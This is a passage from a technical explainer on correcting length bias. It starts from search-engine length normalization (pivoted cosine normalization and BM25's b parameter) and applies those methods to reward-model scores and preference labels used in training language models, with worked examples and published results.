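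Checking whether the labels favour length requires a measure of quality other than preference. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared pairwise preferences for medical answers against detailed grading criteria. Winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones, yet preference was negatively associated with the criteria most critical for safety. Safety is only part of quality, and the longer answers may have been clearer or more informative, but this is good evidence that some of the preference for length does not reflect what matters most in the task.

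*JudgmentBench* (2026) used outputs with several intended levels of quality. Human annotators picked the better output in 66.9% of comparisons, but the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Always choosing the longer output would therefore have picked the better one far more often than the annotators did, and no analysis of their choices could show whether they recognized quality or just liked length.

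### When the preference for length is legitimate

A preference for longer answers isn't a fault if people want them. On this view, labels should reflect the length each question needs, and a correction that removes every link between length and preference would make the scorer worse.

An average can hide differences between types of request. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer in 80% of pairs on requests for explanation and in 30% on brief factual questions. With equal numbers of each, the overall share is 55%, which looks like a slight bias towards length. Forcing both shares to 50% would discard most of the information in the labels about when annotators prefer longer answers.

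*Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) uses preference pairs that represent the tastes of different imagined users. Chosen and rejected answers were about equally long overall, but for one persona, a professor of AI, the chosen answers were markedly longer. The paper suggests this is because professors are assumed to want every detail. A language model reasoned about what each persona would prefer, so the pattern may be a stereotype rather than a fact about professors. Still, it shows that labels can be balanced for length on average and strongly favour it within a group.

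The argument justifies a preference for length that changes with the question or the reader. It is a much weaker defence of labels that favour the longer answer everywhere, or that still favour it when the extra words add nothing. The reversal in *Cheems* suggests that people's preference for length has a limit. The medical results suggest that people, or whoever supplies the preferences, can also favour length at the expense of something more important. Both effects can occur in the same dataset, so the labels need checking before anyone decides how much of the length preference to keep.

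### Three checks on the labels

The cleanest check uses tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics or coding problems. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, and the correct answer is the longer one in exactly half of the pairs. The annotators or LLM judge that labelled the main dataset then label these pairs. If they choose correctly in 90% of pairs when the correct answer is longer and in 78% when it is shorter, they pick the longer answer in (90 + 22) / 2, or 56%, of all pairs, although it is correct in only 50%. A labeller who can verify a calculation has less need to rely on length than one who is judging an essay, so a good result here doesn't show that the labels on open-ended prompts are free of length bias.

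For those prompts, the alternative is to relabel at matched lengths by sampling many answers from two models, keeping pairs whose lengths differ by less than 10%, and having the same annotators judge them. If one model wins 70% of ordinary pairs but 55% of matched ones, 15 points of its win rate depended on length or on something correlated with it, though this comparison can't distinguish between the two.

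*JudgmentBench* used a stricter test that reversed the lengths. Returning annotators compared the same excellent output with a new, longer version of the weaker one, completing 300 judgments. If those judgments were independent, the 95% range would be about ±6 points for a share near 50%, but they came from only twelve people, so *JudgmentBench* calculated its error ranges by resampling annotators. Rewriting an output to make it longer may also change its quality, so if annotators switch to the longer version, a reviewer should check whether it has gained useful content before calling the switch a bias.

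Finally, it helps to draw separate relevance patterns for different types of prompt, such as factual questions, explanations, advice and creative writing. Choosing the types before looking at the labels reduces the risk of mistaking chance differences for real ones. About 400 pairs per type give a 95% range of ±5 points, enough to notice a split like the one in the example above. Within each type, it is useful to separate small differences in length from large ones, since the preference may reverse. Another check is to leave out all the pairs from one answer-writing model at a time and redraw the curves, as Buckley and colleagues did with search runs. If removing one model changes the pattern sharply, the pattern reflects that model's habits more than what readers want. This check will find nothing if all the models write alike, in which case it needs answers from a different source.

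## Set the pivot and the slope: the search engine procedure

Once the labels look sound, the gap between the retrieval and relevance patterns shows which way to correct a scorer. In 1996, Amit Singhal and colleagues used that gap to design a correction with a single number to tune.

### Rotating the normalization line

A search engine with length normalization divides each term weight in a document by a normalization factor, so a larger factor lowers the document's score. The average cosine factor over the TREC documents was 13.36.

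Cosine normalization retrieved too many short documents and too few long ones, so the normalization factor had to rise for short documents and fall for long ones. The retrieval and relevance patterns cross at a length in between, called the pivot. The engine already retrieves documents of that length about as often as it should, so their factor can stay the same. In the formulas below, "pivot" stands for the normalization factor at that length.

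Imagine a graph with the old factor on the horizontal axis and the new factor on the vertical axis. Without a correction, the graph is a straight line through the origin with a slope of 1. The correction holds this line fixed at the pivot and rotates it until it is less steep:

new factor = pivot + slope × (old factor − pivot)

Rearranging gives the usual form:

new factor = (1 − slope) × pivot + slope × old factor

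Beyond the pivot, the rotated line runs below the original, so long documents get a smaller factor and a higher score. Short documents get a larger factor and a lower score. A slope of 1 leaves cosine normalization unchanged, and a slope of 0 switches normalization off by giving every document the same factor. A slope above 1 would penalize long documents more heavily than before, but it can give a short document a factor of zero, which the engine can't divide by. At a slope of 1.5, this happens when the document's old factor is a third of the pivot.

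### Reducing two parameters to one

The formula seems to require two numbers, a pivot and a slope, but only one combination of them affects the ranking. A document's score is a sum over its weights, so multiplying every weight in the collection by the same constant leaves the order of documents unchanged. If the constant is (1 − slope) × pivot, each weight becomes

weight / (1 + c × old factor), where c = slope / ((1 − slope) × pivot)

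Any pivot and slope that give the same c produce the same ranking. Suppose the best ranking comes from a pivot of 10 and a slope of 0.70, which makes c about 0.233. With the pivot fixed at 13.36 instead, a slope of about 0.76 gives the same c. Adjusting the slope can make up for a badly placed pivot, so there is no need to read the crossing point off a noisy plot.

The average of the old factor is a convenient choice of pivot. Dividing the formula by it gives

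new factor = (1 − slope) + slope × (old factor / average old factor)

An average document now has a factor of exactly 1. Singhal and colleagues say such a document is of "appropriate length" and interpret the slope as a "belief in length". With a slope of 0.7, a document of half the average length has a factor of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

| Length | Slope 0 | Slope 0.7 | Slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
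| Half the average | 1 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the average | 1 | 1.7 | 2 |

The table treats the old factor as proportional to length, which is only roughly true of cosine normalization. Compared with a slope of 1, a slope of 0.7 raises the double-length document's score by about 18% and lowers the half-length document's score by about 23%.

The reduction to one parameter holds only for ranking. If an engine returned every document above a fixed score, multiplying all the scores by a constant would change the results.

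### Finding the slope by trial

Singhal and colleagues fixed the pivot at 13.36 and tried five slopes on queries 151–200, then on queries 1–150. The table gives the average precision.

| | Queries 151–200 | Queries 1–150 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 0.2840 | 0.3063 |
| Slope 0.60 | 0.3024 | 0.3405 |
| Slope 0.65 | 0.3097 | 0.3427 |
| Slope 0.70 | 0.3144 | 0.3427 |
| Slope 0.75 | 0.3171 | 0.3411 |
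| Slope 0.80 | 0.3162 | 0.3375 |

The best slope for queries 151–200 was 0.75, which improved on plain cosine by 11.7%. On queries 1–150, slopes of 0.65 and 0.70 both raised average precision by 11.9%, and 0.70 retrieved slightly more relevant documents. On queries 151–200, a slope of 0.60 retrieved fewer relevant documents than plain cosine (6,342 against 6,526) but had higher average precision, probably because it moved relevant documents nearer the top.

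These gains are somewhat inflated, because the slope was chosen and tested on the same queries. In ordinary use, a search engine has no relevance judgments for the queries it receives. Singhal and colleagues therefore took the slope of 0.70 from queries 1–150 and applied it to queries 151–200. Average precision was 0.3144, a gain of 10.7% over plain cosine and about 92% of the largest gain found in the sweep. In the other direction, a borrowed slope of 0.75 keeps about 96% of the best gain on queries 1–150. Precision changes little near its peak, so the slope doesn't have to be exact.

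Both sets of queries searched the same documents, so this test showed only that the slope carried over to new queries. The researchers also compared sub-collections of TREC, including news articles and government notices. A slope learned on one came within 5% of the best slope on all the others. Using 0.70 everywhere improved average precision on every sub-collection, by up to about 22%. But they had found 0.70 on material that included these sub-collections, so the result doesn't show how the slope would perform on an unfamiliar kind of document.

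### When a slope carries over

The transfer depends on the scorer's deviation being systematic: the retrieval pattern must depart from the relevance pattern in a similar way across queries and collections. The relevance patterns themselves can differ, as they did in the TREC tests. Cosine normalization favoured short documents in every collection tested, so one slope below 1 helped in all of them. If it had favoured short news articles but long government notices, the same slope would have improved one ranking and damaged the other.

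He and Ounis (2005), in *Term Frequency Normalisation Tuning for BM25 and DFR Models*, argue that pivoted normalization depends on the collection after all. They say it fits the lengths of documents to the lengths of relevant documents. Because document lengths are distributed differently in each collection, the best parameter also differs, and finding it requires relevance judgments for each collection. This is compatible with the 1996 results, because a deviation can have the same direction in two collections but a different size. News and government documents from one test collection may also have been too similar to show that the best parameter varies.

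Some collections need no length correction. Ferguson and colleagues (2012) found that term frequency and length normalization both worsened the ranking of microblog posts. In other collections, relevance may depend on length in a way that a straight line can't represent. For these, Stanford NLP suggests giving length to a machine-learned scorer as an input, so that the scorer can learn the relationship from judged examples.

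### BM25 and its parameter b

BM25 contains nearly the same correction. It grew out of Okapi, a search system at City University London that did poorly on the long documents at the first TREC conference. According to HathiTrust, a digital library, the Okapi team tried at least 25 versions of its ranking formula between the first and third conferences, and found that adding a parameter to control the amount of length normalization improved results.

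That parameter is b. Robertson and Zaragoza give the weight of a query term as

tf / ( k1 × ((1 − b) + b × dl/avdl) + tf ) × idf

where dl is the document's length and avdl the average length in the collection. The idf can be replaced by a more refined weight if some relevant documents are already known. Setting b to 1 gives the fraction that Robertson and Walker proposed in 1994, which normalizes fully for length, and setting it to 0 removes length from the formula.

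The inner part, (1 − b) + b × dl/avdl, is the pivoted factor with b as the slope and the average length as the pivot. At b = 0.7, it equals 0.65 for a document half the average length, 1 for a document of average length and 1.7 for a document twice the average length, as in the earlier table.

The two methods apply this factor at different points. Pivoted cosine normalization divides the finished weight by it, while BM25 in effect divides only the term frequency, before the ceiling on term frequency takes effect. The consequences are easiest to see with k1 at 1.2 and b at 0.7, leaving out the idf:

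| Occurrences of the term | Half the average length | Average length | Twice the average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Doubling a document's length lowers the weight of a term that occurs once by 28%, but lowers the weight of a term that occurs ten times by only 7%. Dividing the final weight by 1.7 would lower both by 41%. A value of b therefore can't be copied into a pivoted cosine formula, even though both parameters are slopes.

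### Tuning b with relevance judgments

The theory behind BM25 gives no guidance on the value of b. Robertson and Zaragoza report that values between 0.5 and 0.8 worked well in many experiments, with k1 between 1.2 and 2. They say that small changes to the parameters make little difference, but that proper tuning can bring significant gains on a new collection. Engineers still tune the parameters by hand, and *You may know BM25 lets you tune two parameters* (2026) introduces k1 and b as the formula's two familiar settings.

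Tuning requires a set of queries with relevance judgments and a measure such as average precision. The measure changes only when two documents swap places, so there is no smooth gradient for an optimizer to follow. The usual method is to try values and compare the results. Since b lies between 0 and 1, eleven values at steps of 0.1 cover the whole range.

Robertson and Zaragoza describe a more economical search for cases where each trial is expensive:

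1. Split the current range into equal parts and measure performance at every boundary.
2. Centre a new range on the best boundary. If that boundary was inside the old range, make the new range smaller, but only slightly, because the curve can have several peaks. If it was at the edge, make the range larger.
3. Repeat until the range is narrower than the precision required. They usually stopped at two decimal places.

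Because k1 multiplies the whole length factor, the two parameters interact, and it is better to tune them together. One method finds the best value of each while holding the other fixed, then searches along the line from the old pair to the new pair.

A document may also need more than one slope. Robertson and Zaragoza found it useful to give each field its own b when an engine treats titles, body text and the text of incoming links separately. In one web search task from 2003, the tuned values were 0.95 for titles, 0.7 for body text and 0.6 for link text.

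The main expense is the human judgments, and the resulting parameters may not suit another collection. Robertson and Zaragoza recommend tuning only for collections that justify the expense, such as the web, a large company's documents or an important help site.

The gain can also be smaller than it looks. In *A systematic approach to normalization in probabilistic models*, Lipani, Roelleke and colleagues (2018) tuned k1 and b on four collections, starting from standard values of 1.2 and 0.7. The last column below comes from fivefold cross-validation, which repeatedly tunes on four fifths of the queries and tests on the rest.

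| Collection | Tuned b | Average precision, standard values | Tuned and tested on the same queries | Cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquaint (news) | 0.3 | 0.1848 | 0.2023 | 0.1983 |
| TREC disks 4 and 5 | 0.3 | 0.2433 | 0.2614 | 0.2597 |
| eHealth (medical pages) | 0.6 | 0.3729 | 0.4022 | 0.3987 |
| .GOV (government web pages) | 0.7 | 0.1948 | 0.2010 | 0.1937 |

On the first three collections, cross-validated tuning improved average precision by about 7%. On .GOV, the apparent 3% gain disappeared when the test used different queries. The tuned values of b range from 0.3 to 0.7, which supports He and Ounis's view that the best setting depends on the collection, although changes in k1 account for part of the gains.

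### Setting b with few or no judgments

To avoid judging documents in every new collection, He and Ounis use relevance judgments from one training collection to set b on the others. Their method assumes that the best value of b varies between collections, but that b's effect on the documents should be equally strong in all of them.

To measure that effect, they calculate the fraction of its term frequency that a document keeps after normalization:

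1 / ((1 − b) + b × dl/avdl)

At b = 0.5, a document three times the average length keeps half of its raw term frequency after normalization. The procedure sorts all documents that contain at least one query term into 1,000 bins by length, calculates the fraction kept in each bin, and divides it by the fraction for the shortest bin. The variance of these ratios measures how unequally normalization affects documents of different lengths.

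At b = 0, every document keeps its full term counts, so the variance is zero. As b rises, long documents keep less and the variance grows. At high values of b, most documents keep little compared with the very shortest ones, so the variance shrinks again. He and Ounis express the variance as a share of its maximum and record whether b lies on the rising or the falling side.

On the training collection, TREC disks 1 and 2, the best b for short queries was 0.35, where the variance was 86% of its maximum and still rising. For a new collection, the method is to choose the b at which the variance is again 86% of its maximum and still rising. On WT2G, a collection of about 250,000 web pages, that value was 0.30.

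Queries determine which documents the calculation covers. A new engine may have no record of real queries, so He and Ounis generated 200 artificial ones for each collection. Their program picks a random word, retrieves documents that contain it, and extracts the most informative words from the top ten. It then repeats the search with the best of these words instead of the random one, to avoid building a query around a useless word. On the two web collections, artificial and real queries led to almost the same values of b. With BM25, the whole process took between two and sixteen minutes per collection on a 2005-era computer.

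The table compares the chosen b with the usual default of 0.75. Short queries used only the title of each TREC topic, and long queries used the topic's full text.

| Collection | Queries | Chosen b | Average precision at 0.75 | Average precision at chosen b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disks 4 and 5 | Short | 0.40 | 0.2418 | 0.2534 |
| WT2G (web) | Short | 0.30 | 0.2601 | 0.3161 |
| WT10G (web) | Short | 0.27 | 0.1868 | 0.2110 |
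| Disks 4 and 5 | Long | 0.76 | 0.2857 | 0.2858 |
| WT2G (web) | Long | 0.73 | 0.2805 | 0.2802 |
| WT10G (web) | Long | 0.70 | 0.2311 | 0.2338 |

The gain of more than 21% on WT2G overstates what the method adds. The default of 0.75 was a poor setting for short queries, and reusing 0.35 from the training collection would probably have captured most of the improvement. He and Ounis's tests of PL2, another scoring formula, on medium-length queries give a fairer comparison, because the baseline was the best setting from the training collection, carried over unchanged. Against that baseline, the method lost 1.0% on disks 4 and 5 and gained 3.5% on WT2G and 5.4% on WT10G. Only the two gains were statistically significant. Adjusting for the collection therefore helps when the new documents differ in kind from the training documents, but by much less than 21%.

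Lipani, Lupu and colleagues (2015), in *Verboseness Fission for BM25 Document Length Normalization*, removed the need to tune b by changing the formula. In ordinary BM25, b is a guess at how much of a document's extra length is verbosity and how much is scope. They measure one form of verbosity directly, as the average number of times a document uses each of its distinct words. A 300-word document with 150 distinct words scores 2. Their length factor is

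(1 − b) × (document's repetition / average repetition) + b × dl/avdl

With b at 0.5, a document of twice the average length and average repetition has a factor of 1.5, as in BM25. If it also repeats words 1.5 times as much as the average document, the factor rises to 1.75 and the score falls. The method predicts b from the collection's average repetition, with a lower b for collections with more repetition, and needs no relevance judgments. On a varied set of test collections, the results were statistically indistinguishable from the best obtainable, though a statistical test can miss a small difference, particularly when a collection has few queries.

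Another option is to choose the b that spreads retrievability most evenly over the documents. In *Query Length, Retrievability Bias and Performance* (2015), Wilkie and Azzopardi looked for this b in two collections, using a query generated from each document, mostly from its title. The evenness of the spread correlated strongly with how often a query retrieved its source document in the top ten.

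This success measure counts every document as equally worth finding, so it rewards an even spread. Tuning on relevance judgments can give a very different setting. For three-word queries on Aquaint, the most even spread came at b = 0.80, while Lipani and colleagues' tuning for average precision on the same collection gave b = 0.3. The judgments may account for part of the difference, because the pool for Aquaint contained unusually long documents and a low b favours long documents. Without an unbiased sample of judgments, neither value is clearly right.

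### Longer queries need a stronger correction

The best b also depends on query length. In He and Ounis's training collection, it was 0.35 for short queries, 0.65 for medium ones and 0.75 for long ones. In *The effect of query length on normalisation in information retrieval*, Cummins and O'Riordan (2010) confirmed the correlation, which earlier studies had reported. Wilkie and Azzopardi found a similar trend without relevance judgments. On Aquaint, the b that gave the most even spread rose from 0.70 for one-word queries to 0.85 for queries of four or five words.

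Longer queries need a stronger length penalty, probably because long documents have a wider vocabulary. This gives them little advantage on a one-word query, since every matching document contains the same term. But each additional query word gives a long document another chance to match by accident, and the penalty has to offset these matches.

Cummins and O'Riordan (2012), in *A Constraint to Automatically Regulate Document-Length Normalisation*, expressed this as a rule. When two documents of different lengths have equal scores for a query, adding a word to the query that neither document contains should leave the shorter one with the higher score. The longer document had more opportunity to include the word, so the word's absence is stronger evidence against it. BM25 breaks this rule because a missing word adds nothing to either score, so the tie remains. Pivoted normalization and PL2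 also break it.

Their remedy is to multiply document length by P, the probability that a randomly chosen document contains at least one of the query's words. An engine can calculate P before it searches, from the number of documents that contain each word:

P = 1 − product over query words of (N − n + 0.5) / (N + 1)

As before, N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. The length factor becomes (1 − b) + b × P × dl/avdl.

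Suppose each query word occurs in a tenth of all documents. P is then about 0.10 for a one-word query and 0.88 for a twenty-word query. With b set at 0.75, the factor for the one-word query is 0.325 for a document of average length and 0.40 for one twice as long, a ratio of 1.23. For the twenty-word query, the ratio is 1.72. The adjustment has the same effect as using a b of about 0.23 for the short query and 0.72 for the long one, together with a lower k1. Researchers had found values close to these by tuning.

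On WT2G, the best b for ordinary BM25 was 0.2 for short keyword queries and 0.6 for long, wordy ones, but after the adjustment, 0.6 was best for both. Cummins and O'Riordan then compared three versions of BM25 on six collections: the default with b at 0.75, a version tuned separately for each collection and type of query, and the adjusted version with b left at 0.75. The table shows average precision for short keyword queries.

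| Collection | Default | Tuned | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 0.2228 | 0.2446 | 0.2330 |
| FBIS (translated foreign broadcasts) | 0.2306 | 0.2579 | 0.2633 |
| Federal Register | 0.2856 | 0.2875 | 0.2961 |
| Financial Times | 0.2285 | 0.2432 | 0.2406 |
| WT2G | 0.2397 | 0.2963 | 0.2902 |
| WT10G | 0.1707 | 0.1897 | 0.1837 |

Across the six collections and three types of query, the adjusted version beat the default in all eighteen comparisons, though not always by a statistically significant margin. It also beat the tuned version in eight of them, even though that version was tuned on the test queries. Tuning picks one compromise value of b for a whole set of queries, while the adjustment gives each query its own slope.

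## Carry the correction over to reward scores

Pivoted normalization divides a document's score by a length factor. This works because search scores have a true zero, which a document gets when it contains none of the query's words. Rewards have no true zero, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't affect preference training. A length correction should therefore give the same ranking after such a constant is added, which dividing by a length factor doesn't guarantee.

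### Why division fails

Suppose a prompt has two answers. Answer A is of average length and has a reward of 2.0, while answer B is twice as long and has a reward of 2.6. With a slope of 0.5, the pivoted length factor is 1 for A and 1.5 for B. The lower half of the table repeats the calculation for a second reward model. This model gives every answer a reward 10 points lower than the first does, so it makes the same predictions.

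| | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2.0 | 2.6 | B |
| Reward / length factor | 2.0 | 1.73 | A |
| Reward − 10 | −8.0 | −7.4 | B |
| (Reward − 10) / length factor | −8.0 | −4.93 | B |

After division, the short answer wins under the first model and the long answer wins under the second. The order flips once the shift exceeds 0.8 points. Dividing a negative score by a larger factor moves it closer to zero, so the intended penalty on length becomes a bonus.

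Negative rewards are common. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example from FsfairX, a widely used reward model. On a question about why leaves change colour, FsfairX scores a long, well-formatted but false answer at −3.0312 and a short correct one at −3.0468. If the long answer had a length factor of 1.5 and the short one a factor of 1, dividing each reward by its length factor would raise the false answer's score to −2.02 and widen its lead.

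Choosing a zero by hand doesn't solve the problem. If each prompt's average reward is set to zero, answers below the average have negative rewards. Division then pulls every long answer's reward towards the average, lowering the rewards of good answers and raising those of bad ones.

### Subtraction and the missing pivot

The Bradley-Terry formula does contain a quantity with a true zero, namely exp(reward). Subtracting 10 from both rewards divides both exponentials by the same number, and that number cancels out of the preference probability. Dividing the exponential by a length factor gives

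exp(reward) / factor = exp(reward − log factor)

Dividing a search score therefore corresponds to subtracting from a reward. In the example, log 1.5 is about 0.41, so B's reward falls from 2.6 to about 2.2, which is still higher than A's. If both rewards start 10 points lower, B's corrected reward is about −7.8, still higher than A's −8.0.

Nothing guarantees that a learned bias follows a logarithm, so the general form subtracts some curve g:

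corrected reward = reward − g(length)

The simplest curve is a straight line:

corrected reward = reward − slope × (length − pivot)

The slope is now a number of reward points per character or word, and a slope of 0 means no correction. For two answers to one prompt, the corrected difference is

(reward A − reward B) − slope × (length A − length B)

The pivot cancels, so it has no effect here, whereas in a search engine a different slope could offset a badly placed pivot. Likewise, for a curve g, only the shape matters, because adding a constant to g changes nothing.

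In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) put the straight-line version into the training loss, where it also appears only as a slope times the difference in length. They subtract the same term again when they use the trained model. A network that can represent length could learn to add back what the loss subtracts, so this design doesn't guarantee that the bias disappears. Subtracting the correction from the rewards only after training avoids this problem.

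A pivot can matter when developers compare answers to different prompts, for example to filter training data. A single pivot for all prompts still cancels out of the comparison, but a separate pivot for each prompt does not. If each prompt's pivot is the average length of its answers, the correction leaves the prompt's average reward unchanged, whereas a single pivot lowers the rewards of every prompt that calls for long answers.

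Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found evidence that the averages are worth keeping. They selected the 30% of answers with the highest rewards from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each reward the mean reward of separately generated answers to the same prompt. This left the rankings within prompts unchanged, but for all six main reward models the selected answers were less helpful, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Rewards evidently carry some information about differences between prompts, even though Bradley-Terry training doesn't require it.

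### A fixed penalty per character

The simplest correction in use applies the same slope to every reward model. A common choice is 0.001 points per character, so an answer 1,000 characters longer than another loses one point relative to it. If the two would otherwise tie, the longer one's predicted chance of winning falls from 50% to 27%.

Reward models use different scales, which makes a fixed penalty unreliable. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, applied the 0.001 penalty to dozens of models. Eurus-RM-7B's rewards span hundreds of points, so a one-point penalty does almost nothing, and the correlation between reward and length stayed at 0.31. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM's rewards had almost no correlation with length (−0.04) until the penalty pushed it to −0.30.

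Huang and colleagues also tried ten penalties between 0.0001 and 0.1, and 0.001 gave the best average result. That result improved further when they first put each model's rewards on a common scale, which supports the idea that scale is part of the problem. It is only part because a common scale doesn't show how strong a model's length bias is or whether it favors longer or shorter responses.

### Estimating the curve from the rewards

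Huang and colleagues' own method estimates a separate curve for each reward model. It assumes that a reward is the sum of two parts:

reward = true reward + bias(length)

The task is to estimate the bias without knowing the true reward. Three assumptions make this possible:

- Whatever the lengths of two answers, neither is better on average, so true quality doesn't vary with length.
- The data contain enough answers near every length.
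- The bias changes gradually with length.

If all three hold, any systematic change in reward with length must be bias. The simplest estimate of the bias at a given length is the average reward of answers of about that length. Suppose answers of around 500 characters average 1.0 and answers of around 1,500 characters average 1.8. A short answer with a reward of 1.4 is 0.4 above the average for its length, and a long answer with a reward of 1.9 is only 0.1 above. Subtracting the averages turns the long answer's 0.5-point lead into a 0.3-point deficit.

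This local averaging depends on how wide a range of lengths counts as "about that length". A narrow range holds too few answers, and a wide one blurs real changes in the bias. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer locally weighted regression:

1. For each answer, take a fixed fraction of all the scored answers, choosing those nearest to it in length.
2. Give the nearest of these the most weight. The weight is (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is an answer's distance in length and D is the largest distance in the group.
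3. Fit a straight line of reward against length to the weighted answers, and read off its value at the length in question.
4. Reduce the weight of answers whose rewards lie far from the fitted values, and fit again. Repeat this several times.
5. Subtract the final fitted value from the answer's reward.

The method needs only answers that the reward model has already scored, with no labels or retraining. Calibrating about 300,000 of them took 30 seconds on one processor. Regression also works with far less data. It raised accuracy by 2.4 points on random subsets of about 150 pairs, as much as on subsets ten times larger. Local averaging gained only 0.3 points on the small subsets and 1.7 on the large ones.

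### Results in three experiments

The first experiment used RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers. Huang and colleagues corrected 33 reward models with the same settings. The table shows the change in benchmark score, in points.

| Correction | Average | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | +2.18 | +5.97 | −1.76 |
| Local averaging | +2.29 | +8.34 | −2.73 |
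| Regression | +2.93 | +9.01 | −1.03 |
| Fixed penalty, then regression | +3.11 | +9.22 | −1.02 |

The paper's headline gain of 3.11 points comes from combining the two corrections. Regression alone gained 0.75 points more than the fixed penalty, and its worst-case loss was smaller, but it still made five of the 33 models worse.

In the second experiment, Huang and colleagues used eight reward models with a strong length bias to rank 184 language models by their answers to AlpacaEval prompts, then compared these rankings with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from human votes. When they used the leaderboard's February 2024 version, regression raised the rank correlation for all eight reward models, from a range of 0.77–0.93 to a range of 0.91–0.97. When they used the August version, which covered more language models, regression raised the correlation for six reward models and lowered it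 for two, in one case from 0.868 to 0.822.

They also measured how much instructing a language model to be brief or wordy could change its win rate. On their index of this effect, the eight reward models scored between 21% and 38% before correction and between 9% and 12% after regression. The fixed penalty left Eurus-RM-7B unchanged at 37.8%.

The third experiment used corrected rewards for training. Huang and colleagues took five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts and paired the highest-reward answer with the lowest-reward one. They trained a language model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model to favour the preferred answer without reinforcement learning. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval after a statistical adjustment for length.

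| Language model, reward model | Before training | Raw reward | Fixed penalty | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 23.9% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM-8B | 23.9% | 41.0% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 47.0% | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM-8B | 47.0% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 70.5% |

Regression did best in every row of the table, but the fixed penalty achieved 42% to 85% of regression's gain over the raw reward. With FsfairX, Llama's answers grew from 1,967 to 2,404 characters under the raw reward and shrank from 1,967 to 1,867 under regression. Training also lowered the average score on eight knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, but by less with either correction than with the raw reward. The win rates in the table are already adjusted for length, so they favor a method that removes the effect of length from the reward.

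### Does quality really not vary with length?

The first assumption does not hold on RewardBench, where always choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time overall and 90% on the hardest set of chat questions. A correction that lowers the rewards of long answers will gain points on such a test even if it overcorrects for length bias. Huang and colleagues found that multiplying their correction by 1.4 gave the best average gain, 3.14 points, although the worst result for a single model was a loss of 3.08. They recognize that the assumption can fail and suggest adjusting the multiplier when something is known about how quality relates to length.

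Quality can also rise with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones. Subtracting the whole curve would remove the credit those explanations deserve.

In mathematics, the relationship can run strongly the other way, with longer solutions scoring lower. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, studied a network that predicts whether a solution to a mathematics problem will turn out correct. Its average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of solutions to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit, while accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.14. Subtracting the average score at each length would give both groups the same average, even though the short solutions are far more often correct.

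In 1996, Amit Singhal and colleagues measured how the relevance of documents varied with their length and corrected the search engine towards that pattern, rather than assuming that relevance didn't vary with length. Their relevance judgments may have favoured long documents, but assuming that quality doesn't vary with length is also a claim about quality, and it is made without any labels.

The regression's second weakness is that it fits one curve to answers from many prompts. In the earlier example of a factual question and a request for an explanation, the reward falls with length within each prompt, but a straight line through all six answers rises by 0.0043 points per word. Subtracting that line penalizes long answers even more. A line fitted after subtracting each prompt's average reward and average length falls by 0.006 points per word, which calls for the opposite correction. Real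 data show a similar problem. Lamparth and colleagues found that Huang and colleagues' calibration nearly eliminated the pooled correlation with length but slightly raised the within-prompt correlation.

### Subtract only the part that quality doesn't explain

The 1996 method suggests an alternative, which is to label some answers as good or bad and subtract only the part of the reward curve that quality doesn't account for. In symbols,

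reward = prompt constant + s × (1 if the answer is good, 0 if not) + bias(length) + noise

Here, s is the difference in reward between good and bad answers of the same length. Fitting all the terms together separates the bias from the credit for quality, and the separate constants keep differences between prompts out of the curve.

Suppose 40% of short answers and 60% of long answers to a prompt are good, and their average rewards are 1.0 and 1.9. If good answers earn 2 points more than bad ones of the same length, the larger share of good answers accounts for 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points of the 0.9-point difference, and the remaining 0.5 is length bias.

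| | Good, short | Good, long |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Long answers lowered by 0.9 (whole curve) | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Long answers lowered by 0.5 (unexplained part) | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Subtracting the whole curve makes a good long answer lose to an equally good short one.

If the labels are preferences between two answers, a logistic regression does the same job:

P(people prefer A) = σ( w × (reward A − reward B) − c × (length A − length B) )

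A positive c means that the reward model favors length more than people do, and the correction subtracts c/w points per character. If both favor length equally, c is zero and the rewards don't change.

No published study appears to have tried this correction on an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. Li and colleagues came closest with their mathematics network. They first confirmed that part of the decline in its score was bias, because the average fell from 0.92 to 0.61 before the length limit even among correct solutions. To estimate the bias, they sorted 512 solutions with known outcomes into ten length bins. In each bin, they calculated how far correct solutions scored from the average for all correct solutions, did the same for incorrect ones, and averaged the two figures. They then subtracted the result from every score in that bin.

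This removed part of the bias. The correlation between score and length went from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct solutions, but from −0.32 to +0.22 among incorrect ones, because a single offset per bin can't fit two different trends. The network also got slightly worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Some of the offsets must have been estimated from very little data. A bin holds about 51 solutions, so if 92% of the shortest are correct, their bin has only about four incorrect ones to use.

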